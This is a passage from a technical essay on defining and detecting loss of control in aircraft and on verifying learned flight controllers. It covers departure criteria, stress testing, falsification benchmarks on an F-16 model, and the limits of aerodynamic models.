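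An aircraft can also behave badly inside an envelope. Kwatny and colleagues put NASA's Generic Transport Model into a turn near its stall speed and held the controls fixed. At 90 feet per second it settled into the turn. At 87 it left the turn within 20 seconds and began a repeating motion with violent swings, especially in roll. At 85 it fell into a steep and apparently chaotic descent. The plot of angle of attack against sideslip showed a serious problem only at 85. The motion at 87 stayed well contained on that plot, so a test using only those two angles could have missed the problem.

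Wilborn and Foster's limits suit airliners. A fighter in a simulated dogfight would leave the attitude envelope within seconds, so anyone testing a learned agent on a fighter has to choose new limits and then check again how many crossings indicate a loss of control. If the agent sends commands to a conventional control law, the tester also has to choose whether to plot the agent's command or the resulting surface position in the dynamic envelopes. The two can differ widely, and only a plot of the agent's command would show whether the aircraft is doing what the agent commanded.

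### Departure criteria computed from the aerodynamic model

Engineers can plot a flight against an envelope only after it has been flown or simulated. But they can calculate departure criteria at every point in the aerodynamic model's tables before a controller exists, because the criteria require only that model and the moments of inertia.

Two stability derivatives matter most. $C_{n_\beta}$ is the change in yawing-moment coefficient per radian of sideslip. It is positive when the aircraft has weathervane stability. $C_{l_\beta}$ is the corresponding change in rolling-moment coefficient, and it is negative when the aircraft rolls away from the sideslip, as most do.

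Suppose that an aircraft at angle of attack $\alpha$ picks up a small sideslip $\beta$. Rolling and yawing both change the sideslip, approximately as

$$\dot\beta \approx p\sin\alpha - r\cos\alpha$$

The first term is the exchange of angle of attack for sideslip that occurs when an aircraft rolls about its own long axis. The sideslip itself produces a rolling acceleration of $\bar q S b\,C_{l_\beta}\beta/I_x$ and a yawing acceleration of $\bar q S b\,C_{n_\beta}\beta/I_z$. Differentiating the first equation and substituting these gives

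$$\ddot\beta \approx -\frac{\bar q S b}{I_z}\left[C_{n_\beta}\cos\alpha - \frac{I_z}{I_x}C_{l_\beta}\sin\alpha\right]\beta$$

The expression in brackets is the dynamic directional stability, $C_{n_\beta,\text{dyn}}$. It works like the stiffness of a spring, so when it is positive, sideslip produces an acceleration that reduces the sideslip. If it is negative, the sideslip grows and the aircraft departs from controlled flight.

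Because $C_{l_\beta}$ is normally negative, the minus sign in front of it makes the second term stabilising. Its weight grows with $\sin\alpha$ and with $I_z/I_x$, which is large for a slender fighter. The fighter that Nguyen and colleagues studied could therefore lose its weathervane stability at low speed without diverging.

An illustrative aircraft at 30 degrees angle of attack might have $C_{n_\beta} = -0.15$ and $C_{l_\beta} = -0.05$ per radian, with $I_z/I_x = 6$. Then

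$$C_{n_\beta,\text{dyn}} = (-0.15)(0.866) - 6\,(-0.05)(0.5) = -0.130 + 0.150 = +0.020$$

The aircraft is barely stable. The fin no longer helps, and the tendency to roll away from the sideslip only just makes up for it, so a modest error in either derivative could reverse the sign of the result. In the units used by the design guides, the result is about 0.00035 per degree. *Investigation of Current and Proposed Aircraft Departure Susceptibility Criteria* (Seltzer, 1990) cites a recommended minimum of 0.004, more than eleven times as much. The frequency of the sideslip motion varies roughly with the square root of the stiffness, so it would be less than a third of what it would be at that minimum.

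This result also assumes that nobody moves the ailerons. A pilot or policy that wants to keep the wings level will use them to cancel the roll caused by sideslip, and ailerons yaw the aircraft as well. At high angle of attack this is often adverse yaw, which swings the nose away from the intended turn. The lateral control departure parameter includes this effect:

$$\text{LCDP} = C_{n_\beta} - C_{l_\beta}\,\frac{C_{n_{\delta_a}}}{C_{l_{\delta_a}}}$$

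$C_{n_{\delta_a}}$ and $C_{l_{\delta_a}}$ are the yawing and rolling effects of the ailerons. The parameter is the weathervane stability that remains while the ailerons keep the aircraft from rolling. Adverse yaw makes the fraction negative, and when $C_{l_\beta}$ is also negative, the second term reduces the total. A negative total indicates that roll reversal is likely and that departure is likely to follow.

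The illustrative aircraft fails this test. Engineers calculate the parameter in axes aligned with the direction of flight, where the aircraft's two sideslip derivatives are about −0.105 and −0.118. If the ailerons produce half as much adverse yaw as roll, the fraction is −0.5 and the parameter is −0.105 − 0.059, or about −0.16. So the aircraft would recover from a small sideslip if left alone, but it could depart if the controller tried to level the wings with aileron.

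For this reason, engineers usually read the two numbers together. Seltzer describes how Weissman plotted one against the other in 1971 and used simulated flights to mark regions of increasing departure severity and spin risk. The regions agreed well with flight data from four aircraft types. Other researchers later moved the boundaries, partly based on piloted simulation.

Both criteria come from equations for small disturbances in straight flight, with no initial sideslip and no rotation. They leave out the coupling that raises the nose in a fast roll. They also assume that the moments are proportional to sideslip, but Seltzer shows F-18 data at 30 degrees angle of attack that clearly break this assumption. A swing can still grow from one cycle to the next when $C_{n_\beta,\text{dyn}}$ is positive, because the formula omits damping. Any effect missing from the aerodynamic model is also missing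 from the criteria, so the polynomial models of Grauer and Morelli would give reassuring values even where a real fin had stopped working.

With a neural network in the loop there is another difficulty. Designers can extend the lateral parameter to an aircraft whose rudder moves in a fixed proportion $K$ to the ailerons:

$$\text{LCDP}_K = C_{n_\beta} - C_{l_\beta}\,\frac{C_{n_{\delta_a}} + K\,C_{n_{\delta_r}}}{C_{l_{\delta_a}} + K\,C_{l_{\delta_r}}}$$

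A network has no single $K$. Its mix of rudder and aileron can change with angle of attack, rotation rate and speed, and, if the policy has memory, with recent events. The criteria therefore describe the airframe much more than the aircraft with its controller. A good policy may fly safely where $C_{n_\beta,\text{dyn}}$ is negative, in which case the criterion gives a false alarm. A policy that reacts too strongly or too late may lose control of an airframe that meets both criteria. The criteria are still useful for choosing where to test hardest, but they should not be used to decide whether a learned controller passes.

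### Measures of the aircraft and controller together

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the aircraft, flown by a particular controller, returns to the condition it is supposed to hold. A one-variable example shows how it depends on both. Suppose that an aircraft is unstable in pitch and that its deviation $x$ from the intended angle of attack, in degrees, follows

$$\dot x = x + u, \qquad |u| \le 8$$

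where $u$ is the effect of the elevator in degrees per second. From a deviation of 6 degrees, full elevator brings the aircraft back, at 2 degrees per second to begin with. From 9 degrees, the deviation grows whatever the controller does. A controller that uses full elevator when necessary can recover from anything below 8 degrees. A policy that never learned to use more than half the elevator can recover only from below 4, although it flies the same aircraft.

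If the flight envelope in this example extends to an angle of attack of 10 degrees, an aircraft at 9 degrees is still inside the envelope but certain to leave it. Kwatny and colleagues define the safe set as the part of an envelope where some permitted control can keep the aircraft within that envelope. They argue that leaving the safe set is, in a strict sense, already loss of control, though the aircraft may still be recoverable. A simulation that checked only an angle-of-attack limit would record the loss later, when the aircraft crossed 10 degrees.

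For a full aircraft, such sets are hard to compute. Pfifer, Venkataraman and Seiler note in *Quantifying Loss of Control Envelopes via Robust Tracking Analysis* that the calculations generally involve solving Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which describe how the boundary of such a set changes over time. The F-16 model of Garza and Morelli has 13 state variables, and a grid with only ten values for each would contain ten trillion points. Starting simulated flights from many different states and recording which ones recover takes less computation. This map has gaps between the tested points, and it applies only to the controller used in the tests.

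Pfifer and colleagues propose a measure that needs less computing. They calculate how large the error between commanded and actual motion can become relative to the command, allowing a different amount of error at each frequency. A well-designed controller scores no more than 1 within the normal envelope. They set the boundary of acceptable flight at a score of 1.3 and suggest refining that figure with any available flight data. The calculation can include errors in the aerodynamic model and flight conditions that change with time, but it assumes that the controller is linear at each flight condition, which a neural network is not. Engineers can still record a learned controller's tracking error in simulated flights, but the results cover only the commands they tried.

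Oscillation needs its own measure because an aircraft can swing back and forth without crossing any limit. Once the command is steady, a program can compare successive peaks, and if they do not shrink, the oscillation is sustained. The measure also needs a minimum amplitude so that it does not flag harmless motion. The interception policy described earlier, for example, swung its rudder continuously but still carried out interceptions.

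An actuator is saturated when it has reached its stop or is moving at its maximum speed, as happened in the final limit cycle of the X-15-3. The controller is then less able to correct errors. Short periods of saturation are normal in hard manoeuvres, though, so the duration and the number of actuators saturated at once both matter.

Engineers can also count a loss of control when the aircraft fails to return to steady flight within a set time or height loss. This works for any controller and does not count large excursions if the aircraft recovers in time. The height limit has to match the intended use. An 8-second recovery at an average descent rate of 100 metres per second uses 800 metres, which is acceptable if it starts at 6,000 metres, but an aircraft starting at 600 metres would hit the ground. A successful recovery can also be an artefact of the model. If the simulated aircraft passed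 through 70 degrees angle of attack, where the model used extrapolated data, the real aircraft might not have recovered.

### Early warning on quadcopters

All of these measures identify a loss once it is under way or complete. In *Loss-of-Control Prediction of a Quadcopter Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Altena, van Beers and de Visser (2023) tried to predict loss of control from onboard measurements alone. They deliberately made small quadcopters lose control in 172 real flights at Delft University of Technology, most with a 56-gram drone. In the main series, they commanded a yaw rate of 2,000 degrees per second. The drone spun as commanded, then rocked more and more in roll and pitch until it flipped. They dated the loss to the moment when roll or pitch passed 90 degrees and kept increasing.

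Four types of recurrent neural network, which process measurements in sequence and retain some memory of earlier ones, were trained to detect the dangerous manoeuvre and estimate the time left before loss of control. They predicted the loss about two seconds ahead, with a typical error of 0.4 seconds. The rotor commands gave the clearest warning, reaching their upper or lower limits before the drone flipped, while the measured rotor speeds did not. The flight controller was commanding more than the motors delivered, which was visible in its commands before the attitude passed 90 degrees.

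The two seconds partly reflect how the experiment worked. In the training flights, loss of control came on average 1.98 seconds after the manoeuvre began. When the researchers fitted smaller propellers, one drone took 5.5 seconds to lose control. The networks detected the manoeuvre promptly, but their countdown still began at about two seconds because they had largely learned how long the manoeuvre lasted in the training flights.

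When the researchers commanded an extreme pitch rate instead, every network failed to detect the danger, even in the two flights with the longest time to react. Altena (2022), in the thesis *Loss-of-Control Prediction*, had already concluded that the predictors work only for losses caused by excessive yaw commands. The pitch flights also required a new definition of loss, because a drone that flips on command passes 90 degrees while still under control. The researchers therefore dated the loss to the start of an uncommanded roll.

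Rotor or surface saturation is easy to record in any simulation and needs no training to serve as a warning sign. It would be a less reliable warning with some learned controllers than with the conventional one on these drones, because a policy that habitually commands full deflection would trigger it in ordinary flight.

### Strict and loose thresholds

Each of these measures needs a threshold. A stricter threshold counts smaller excursions as a loss of control, so it catches more of the real dangers but also flags more flights that were never in trouble.

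Suppose a controller flies 10,000 simulated flights and loses control in 20 of them. A strict sideslip limit of 10 degrees might flag 500 flights, including 19 of the 20, which leaves engineers with 481 false alarms to examine. A loose limit of 25 degrees might flag only 40 flights, including 14 of the 20, and miss the other six. These figures are invented, but the imbalance is realistic because losses are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate soon produces more false alarms than there are losses.

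Requiring a warning to persist before accepting it is another way to loosen a threshold. Altena and colleagues accepted a warning only after 20 consecutive milliseconds of positive output. Even so, in the worst of their five flights in the wind from a large fan, one network gave two false warnings before the manoeuvre began. They did not study the trade-off between false alarms, missed losses of control and detection time. All their flights ended in loss of control, and they kept only the five seconds before each manoeuvre as examples of normal flight. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often such a detector would raise a false alarm in hours of ordinary flying, or in a violent manoeuvre that ends safely.

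The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. In simulation, an unnecessary alarm uses some computing and an engineer's time, so a strict threshold makes sense for the first pass, followed by a check of whether each flagged aircraft recovered. In flight, where an alarm may trigger a safety trip, the same threshold could end a test every few minutes. Engineers can also count losses at several thresholds. If the count hardly changes between sideslip limits of 15 and 25 degrees, the exact limit matters little. If the count doubles when the limit is tightened from 25 to 15 degrees, many flights reached a peak sideslip between the two, and those flights are worth examining individually.

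## Searching simulations for dangerous behaviour

Once engineers have set a threshold for loss of control, a program can label every simulated flight as safe or failed. They still have to choose which flights to simulate, because nobody can simulate them all. Ten starting conditions with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, even before counting different control inputs during the flight. Random sampling chooses flights without using earlier results and estimates a failure rate. Directed search uses earlier results to choose flights that seem more likely to fail. Some analytical methods need no sampling and can occasionally prove that a whole set of flights is safe.

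### Random sampling

Random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, works as follows:

1. Engineers assign a range or a probability distribution to each uncertain quantity, such as starting speed and attitude, mass, centre of gravity, aerodynamic coefficients, gusts, sensor errors, delay and the commands the controller receives.
2. For each flight, the program draws one value for every quantity and runs the controller.
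3. It records whether the flight crossed the threshold, and stores the random seed so that engineers can replay any failure exactly.
4. The number of failures divided by the number of flights is the estimated failure rate.

A controller that fails in 20 of 10,000 flights has an estimated failure rate of 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.31 percent. If no flight fails, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Suppose that each flight fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ flights are then safe with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes such a clean result only 5 percent likely:

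$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand clean flights bound the failure rate at 0.3 percent. A bound of one in a million needs about three million clean flights. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) reports a search that simulated 400 F-16 flights in 513 seconds. At that pace, three million flights would take about 45 days on one such computer, which is slow but feasible. One failure in n flights raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then retrain the policy, they have a new controller and must count its flights from zero.

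The bound applies to the average over the conditions drawn. A combination of rear centre of gravity and hard roll command might make the aircraft depart every time but occur in only one flight in a thousand. A batch of 1,000 flights would have a 37 percent chance of missing it.

The ranges over which the simulation's parameters vary matter as much as the number of flights. Some of the F-16 test cases that Heidlauf and colleagues published scale all six aerodynamic coefficients up or down by as much as 40 percent. This covers aircraft that respond more weakly or strongly than the original model. But multiplying a coefficient by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 never changes its sign, so no number of these flights would show a roll reversal that the original tables lack.

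The bound applies only to the simulated aircraft. For example, the textbook F-16 model cannot produce a nose slice. If it completed three million flights at Mach 0.9 without a failure, the calculated failure rate would be below one in a million, but that bound would not apply to a real aircraft that does have a nose slice.

If a controller learns in flight, each simulated flight should also randomise the learning algorithm's starting parameters and the moment it begins to learn. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that a learning algorithm can settle on different parameters depending on its starting values, and that a reboot or a pilot may restart it in mid-flight.

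Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested the adaptive neural network for NASA's modified F-15 in simulation with six faulty settings of the canards, the small control surfaces ahead of the wings. The network clearly reduced the pitch disturbance when the canards worked backwards, but made almost no difference when they were too effective. These results are useful, but estimating a failure rate would require random cases rather than six hand-picked ones at a single speed and altitude.

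### Falsification

If failures are rare, most random flights are uninformative. Falsification searches for a failure directly, by turning the safety requirement into a number and minimising it. The number is called robustness. It is positive when the flight met the requirement and negative when it did not, and its size is the margin. For a requirement that sideslip stay below 15 degrees, the robustness is

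$$\rho = \min_t\,\bigl(15^\circ - |\beta(t)|\bigr)$$

A flight whose sideslip peaks at 9 degrees scores 6, one that peaks at 14 scores 1, and one that reaches 17 scores −2 and counts as a failure. The objective is

$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\ \rho(x_0, u)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting state and $u$ the history of commands or disturbances. The search stops at the first negative value. A pass-or-fail label would treat the flights at 9 and 14 degrees alike, but the robustness shows which one came closer to failing.

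Optimisers choose the next flight in different ways. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries flights that look promising or come from poorly explored regions. Surrogate methods train a fast imitation of the simulator, search it for a failure, and then repeat that flight in the original simulator in case the imitation was wrong.

The way engineers represent the commands limits what any of these searches can find. They usually reduce a command history to a few control points and interpolate between them. With one control point per second, the stick cannot swing back and forth twice a second, so the search cannot directly command the fast reversals that a rate-limited surface fails to keep up with.

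The score can also mislead the optimiser. If a requirement limits both sideslip in degrees and altitude in metres, the robustness is the smaller of two margins in different units. An aircraft 1 degree inside its sideslip limit and 300 metres above the ground scores 1, and a dive to 50 metres would not change the score. Dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity reduces the problem. Yes-or-no signals, such as whether a limiter is active, are harder to handle because the score stays flat until the signal switches, so the optimiser has no direction to follow.

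### The public F-16 benchmark

Heidlauf and colleagues released their F-16 simulation with verification problems at three levels of difficulty. The easiest concerns engine control and has two variables. The middle one has seven, covers pitch and altitude, and requires the load factor to stay between −2 and 9 g. The hardest uses all 16 variables, 13 from the textbook F-16 model and three from the flight control law. Here an automatic system must recover the aircraft from a dive by rolling the wings level and then pulling up at 5 g until the nose is above the horizon. The main requirement is that the aircraft does not hit the ground. In one case it starts at 3,600 feet, banked 45 degrees, with its nose 72 degrees below the horizon.

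ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, uses a reduced version of this problem. Only the initial roll (36 to 51 degrees), pitch (−72 to −63 degrees) and heading vary, and each simulated flight lasts 15 seconds (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). Teams normally run each tool ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. In 2026, four tools found a crash in all ten runs, taking 46 to 389 simulations on average.

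The most surprising result is that a large language model proposed a flight that crashed on its first attempt in every run. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-5-mini the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of any earlier flights, and asked it for the next flight to try. The table compares this result with others, including those from Khandait (2025) in *ARCH-COMP 2025*.

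| Search method | Runs that found a crash | Average simulations needed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10 of 10 | 372 | Kundu and colleagues |
| Bayesian optimisation | 10 of 10 | 123 | Khandait |
| FReaK, a surrogate method | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Khandait |
| Language model gpt-5-mini | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues |
| Language model gpt-oss-20b | 9 of 10 | 12.4 | Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues |
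| Part-X, which also estimates the failing share | 0 of 10 | – | Khandait and colleagues |

These numbers make the tools look somewhat better than they are, because the reduced problem is small. Heading should make no difference over flat ground without wind, which leaves two inputs to search. One competing team wrote a hint for its tool that favours the largest roll angle and the steepest dive, so the crashes probably lie near that corner of the search space. A plain grid of 20 by 20 points would include the corner and take 400 simulations, about as many as the decision tree needed. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed the names of the inputs, a smaller language model still needed only 3.3 simulations on average. It probably succeeded by trying the ends of the ranges, which requires no knowledge of flying.

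It is also unclear how far the slower tools beat random sampling, because the organisers did not run it on this problem in 2025. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) excluded every benchmark on which random search succeeded in more than half of its trials of 75 simulations each, but kept the F-16. Random flights therefore probably crash less than about 0.9 percent of the time. If the true share is just below that figure, random sampling would need about 110 simulations on average, slightly fewer than Bayesian optimisation needed.

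Simulation counts can also leave out the work of training a tool. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that, once trained, needed a single simulation on some problems in the 2019 competition.

The decision tree finds regions of dangerous starting conditions as well as individual crashes, an advantage that the table does not show. It divides the starting conditions into regions and predicts the robustness in each. Kundu and colleagues needed 400 simulations to find one crash but only 500 to find fifty. An engineer can do more with a rule that describes a dangerous region, such as "roll above this angle and pitch below that one", than with a single bad flight.

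None of these crashes came from a learned controller. The benchmark's flight control law is conventional and tuned at a single flight condition, and the simulation has no sensor or actuator models. But a search tool only needs to run the simulation and read the outcome, so engineers can replace the control law with a learned policy. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) already uses learned control of an F-16 as its case study and states its requirements in the formal language that falsification tools use.

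The competition also includes neural-network controllers for other machines, and the language model's results on those are weaker. One network holds a magnet at a chosen height above an electromagnet. With a budget of 100 simulations per run, gpt-5-mini found a violation of the controller's main requirement in one run of ten. Random sampling found one in all ten runs, after 39 simulations on average. For another requirement on the same controller, the language model found a violation on its first attempt every time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest that the method works best where the names of inputs and outputs reveal cause and effect, as "throttle" and "speed" do. Variable names would not reveal a policy's odd reaction to a particular mix of sideslip and roll rate, so I don't expect language models to replace numerical search for learned flight controllers soon.

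### Likely failures and rare failures

Falsification may return a crash that requires a string of gusts no aircraft will ever meet. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances, such as gusts and sensor errors, while the controller under test stays fixed. (Some training methods use a similar adversary, but there the controller changes too.) The objective is

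$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the flight ends in failure}$$

where $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $p(a_t \mid s_t)$ its probability density in the current state $s_t$. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats this as a reinforcement-learning problem, with a reward that depends on how likely each disturbance is and whether a failure has occurred.

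If gusts are normally distributed, a gust of $k$ standard deviations lowers the sum by $k^2/2$. One gust of 4 standard deviations lowers it by 8, and four gusts of 1.5 standard deviations lower it by only 4.5 in total. If both sequences make the aircraft depart, the second will score higher in the search because it is about 33 times as likely. Engineers may well overlook such a sequence, because no single gust in it looks dangerous.

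The method's main results in aviation concern collisions and navigation, not loss of control. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results became part of the system's certification case. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the method searched software that predicts an airliner's path and found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline searches did. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies the method to learned controllers that steer using camera images, and the disturbances are small changes to those images.

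The ACAS X work also searched for encounters in which the prototype failed but the older system did not. The same comparison would suit a learned flight controller, with a conventional control law as the baseline. If only the learned policy loses control, that suggests a fault in the policy, whereas a flight in which both lose control may demand more than the aircraft can physically do.

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure but does not estimate how often failures happen. Importance sampling does, with far fewer flights than ordinary random sampling. The program draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, and then corrects for having done so. Each failed flight counts by its weight, the ratio of its true probability density $p(x)$ to the density $q(x)$ from which it came:

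$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf 1[\text{flight } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The best $q$ is the one that makes this estimate vary least. Suppose that an aircraft departs whenever an upward gust exceeds 4 standard deviations, which happens in about 3 of every 100,000 flights. Ordinary sampling needs about 3.2 million flights to estimate that rate to within 10 percent (one standard error). If the program draws gusts centred on 4 standard deviations instead of zero, the aircraft departs in about half the flights, and roughly 450 flights give the same precision.

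That saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If downward gusts of the same size also cause a departure, the shifted distribution will almost never produce them. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and the scatter in the results won't show the error. Engineers can reduce this risk by running a falsification search first and including every kind of failure it finds in the shifted distribution.

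### Analysis in place of sampling

Bifurcation analysis looks for the steady motions an aircraft can settle into, such as level flight, a turn or a spin. A program finds a state in which all the rates of change are zero, then repeatedly moves one control slightly and finds the new steady state, tracing a curve. At each point it also calculates whether a small disturbance would die away or grow. A bifurcation is a point where the number or stability of the steady motions changes. In the turn that Kwatny and colleagues studied, for example, steady flight changed to a repeating motion as the speed fell.

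A one-variable equation shows why pilots and controllers can be caught out:

$$\dot x = u + x - x^3$$

As the control $u$ rises slowly from −1, the state $x$ changes smoothly until $u$ reaches 0.385. The steady state then disappears, and $x$ jumps from about −0.58 to 1.15. Moving the control back a little does not undo the jump, because $x$ returns only once $u$ falls below −0.385. Similarly, stopping some spins takes much more control than starting them.

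The method follows a curve and needs no grid, so it can handle a full rigid-body aircraft together with a neural-network policy. It works best with smooth aerodynamic functions, because interpolated tables have kinks. It tracks steady motions as one or two controls change. With ten uncertain parameters, engineers must again choose which combinations to examine. The method may also miss a departure during a rapid roll that never settles into a steady motion.

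Reachability analysis covers changing motion. It starts from a set of states and calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach at each later moment, for every disturbance within given limits. If that set never includes a dangerous state, engineers have proved that none of those flights can become dangerous, which no amount of sampling can prove.

The calculated set of possible states tends to grow faster than the true one. Suppose a tool encloses the possible states in a square box aligned with the axes. If the motion rotates the box by 45 degrees, the tool needs a new box 1.41 times as wide. After ten such steps the box is 32 times its original width, even if the true set has not grown at all. Better tools use other shapes and split the starting set into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces rises steeply with the number of variables. Grid methods, already impractical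 for the full F-16, become impractical with fewer variables than these tools. At 50 points per variable, even the seven variables of the middle F-16 problem require 780 billion points.

The full F-16 model is also hard to analyse because its tables make the equations non-smooth and its engine behaves differently above 70 percent throttle. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti and Collins, 2025) describes a competition that tested five reachability tools on seven nonlinear problems. But the F-16 results in the table above all come from searches for crashes, and none proves that the recovery system always works.

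Neural-network verification examines the network itself and can prove, for instance, that a policy never commands full rudder for any input within stated ranges. Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that researchers have verified about 50 safety-related properties for the networks of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. One of these properties is that the system gives no alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

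Such a proof covers single decisions, but loss of control builds up over many decisions, each of which changes what the controller measures next. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that properties proved of the ACAS Xu networks alone do not imply that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Proving that requires an analysis that includes the aircraft's motion, which has the same growth problem as reachability analysis.

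Even when a neural network replaces the aircraft's equations, it can be too large to search for failures. Kundu and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers and 992 neurons to imitate the F-16 simulation, then used verification software to look for a crash in the imitation. The software used up its 6 gigabytes of memory. A faster method, which follows the network's gradients towards a failure, found nothing within an hour, while their decision tree found a crash in about nine minutes.

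### When no failure is found

Each method entitles an engineer to say something different when it finds no failure. All of the statements below apply to the simulated aircraft.

| Method | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | The failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, for conditions drawn in the same way |
| Falsification | This search found no failing flight with this number of simulations |
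| Adaptive stress testing | This search found no likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure |
| Importance sampling | The failure rate is low, if the chosen distribution reached every kind of failure |
| Bifurcation analysis | The steady motions traced are stable over the range of controls examined |
| Reachability analysis | No flight from the starting set fails within the stated time and disturbance limits |
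| Neural-network verification | The network's output has the stated property for every input in the range |

A search that finds no violation is only weak evidence that a controller is safe. The competition's steam condenser problem, which uses a recurrent neural network as the controller, shows why. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average, while the other tools that tried the problem found none. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool found a violation that year. Someone who saw only the 2026 results might have concluded that the controller was safe.

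Some directed-search tools also try to estimate the probability of failure. Part-X divides the space of inputs into regions, fits a statistical model to the scores in each, and estimates the share of inputs that fail. On the F-16 it found no crash and gave a 95 percent upper bound of zero for that share, although Bayesian optimisation from the same toolbox found a crash in every run. Part-X also gave a bound of zero for a car's gear-change requirement, even though it had found violations in all ten runs. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation of that requirement, which suggests that more than 1 percent of inputs fail. Unlike the 3/n rule, which requires only independent draws, Part-X's bound also requires the fitted model to be right.

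Engineers can test a search method by planting a known fault, such as enough added delay to make the aircraft oscillate after a large command, and checking whether the search finds it. If the search misses the fault, its failure to find problems in the original controller is little evidence that the controller is safe. If it finds the fault, they can search the unmodified controller, fix any problems they find, and then test the controller on a large random sample of cases that were not used in training or repairs.

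## Where the aerodynamic model is wrong

Even a thorough search is limited by the accuracy of the aerodynamic model. The model is usually accurate in cruise, where the air follows the surface of the wing and the forces change smoothly. It becomes less accurate as the aircraft approaches loss of control, partly because of how the air behaves there and partly because of how engineers collect the data.

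### Why the errors collect near loss of control

Once the airflow separates from a wing, the forces depend on where it separates, and a small change in angle of attack can move that point a long way. *Historical Review of Uncommanded Lateral-Directional Motions at Transonic Conditions* (Chambers and Hall, 2003) describes how this happens near the speed of sound. The separated region behind a shock wave on top of the wing can jump forward to the leading edge, and much of the lift abruptly disappears. If the aerodynamic table has an entry only every five degrees of angle of attack, linear interpolation makes that abrupt loss of lift look gradual.

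One wing may also stall before the other because of a slight difference in shape or a passing disturbance. This causes wing drop, an abrupt and irregular roll that Chambers and Hall say can exceed 90 degrees in severe cases. An aerodynamic model normally does not include this effect. Because aircraft are nearly symmetrical, the model has no rolling moment at zero sideslip when the controls are centred.

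Even a small missing moment can roll an aircraft quickly. With the published dimensions and inertia of an F/A-18 Hornet, a rolling-moment coefficient of 0.01 at Mach 0.9 and 25,000 feet produces a roll acceleration of about 166 degrees per second squared, enough to bank the aircraft 30 degrees in well under a second.

Separated flow also depends on the aircraft's recent motion, because air takes time to detach and reattach. Suppose the flow takes about 0.2 seconds to adjust and the nose is rising at 30 degrees per second. The flow then lags about 6 degrees behind the angle of attack, so the wing stalls at a higher angle than usual. When the nose comes down at the same rate, the wing stays stalled until about 6 degrees below the angle where it would normally recover. This difference disappears if the aircraft pitches slowly.

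With hysteresis, the lift at a given angle of attack depends on whether the angle is rising or falling, however slowly it changes. A wing might stall at 20 degrees as the angle increases and recover only when it falls back to 16. At 18 degrees, the wing can therefore produce two lift forces, but an ordinary table holds only one.

The history of an aircraft's motion can matter a great deal, as it did for the F-4 Phantom. When an aircraft rolls right, its right wing moves down and meets the air at a larger angle. Below the stall, that wing gains lift and resists the roll. Beyond the stall, it loses lift, which drives the roll further. Chambers and Hall report that NASA rocked an F-4 model in a wind tunnel near its stall and found that the damping depended on the size of the motion. Swings of less than about 5 degrees tended to grow, while swings of more than 10 degrees tended to die away. Faster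 rocking was also stable. The aircraft therefore settled into a steady rolling oscillation called wing rock, which NASA could reproduce in simulation only with a model that included the effects of swing size and rocking speed. The textbook F-16 model cannot represent these effects because it has only one roll-damping value for each angle of attack.

Better data is hardest to collect in the conditions where it would help most. According to Chambers and Hall, wind-tunnel models sometimes moved violently near maximum lift, and engineers usually cut those tests short to protect the model and the tunnel. Engineers also could not tell how much a small model's low Reynolds number affected any difference between its wings. Very few measurements of roll damping in heavily separated flow near the speed of sound had been published. Their review lists more than 20 aircraft programmes with substantial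 uncommanded rolling or yawing motions, typically discovered in early flight tests.

A model based on tests without a ground surface omits ground effect, an error unrelated to stalling. Near a runway, the ground restricts the downward flow of air behind the wing, which changes both lift and pitching moment. This effect fades within seconds of take-off.

### How a small error reverses a prediction

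The illustrative aircraft used earlier to explain departure criteria was barely stable at 30 degrees angle of attack. Its weathervane derivative $C_{n_\beta}$ was −0.15, its roll derivative $C_{l_\beta}$ was −0.05 and its inertia ratio $I_z/I_x$ was 6. With everything except the roll derivative fixed, the dynamic directional stability is

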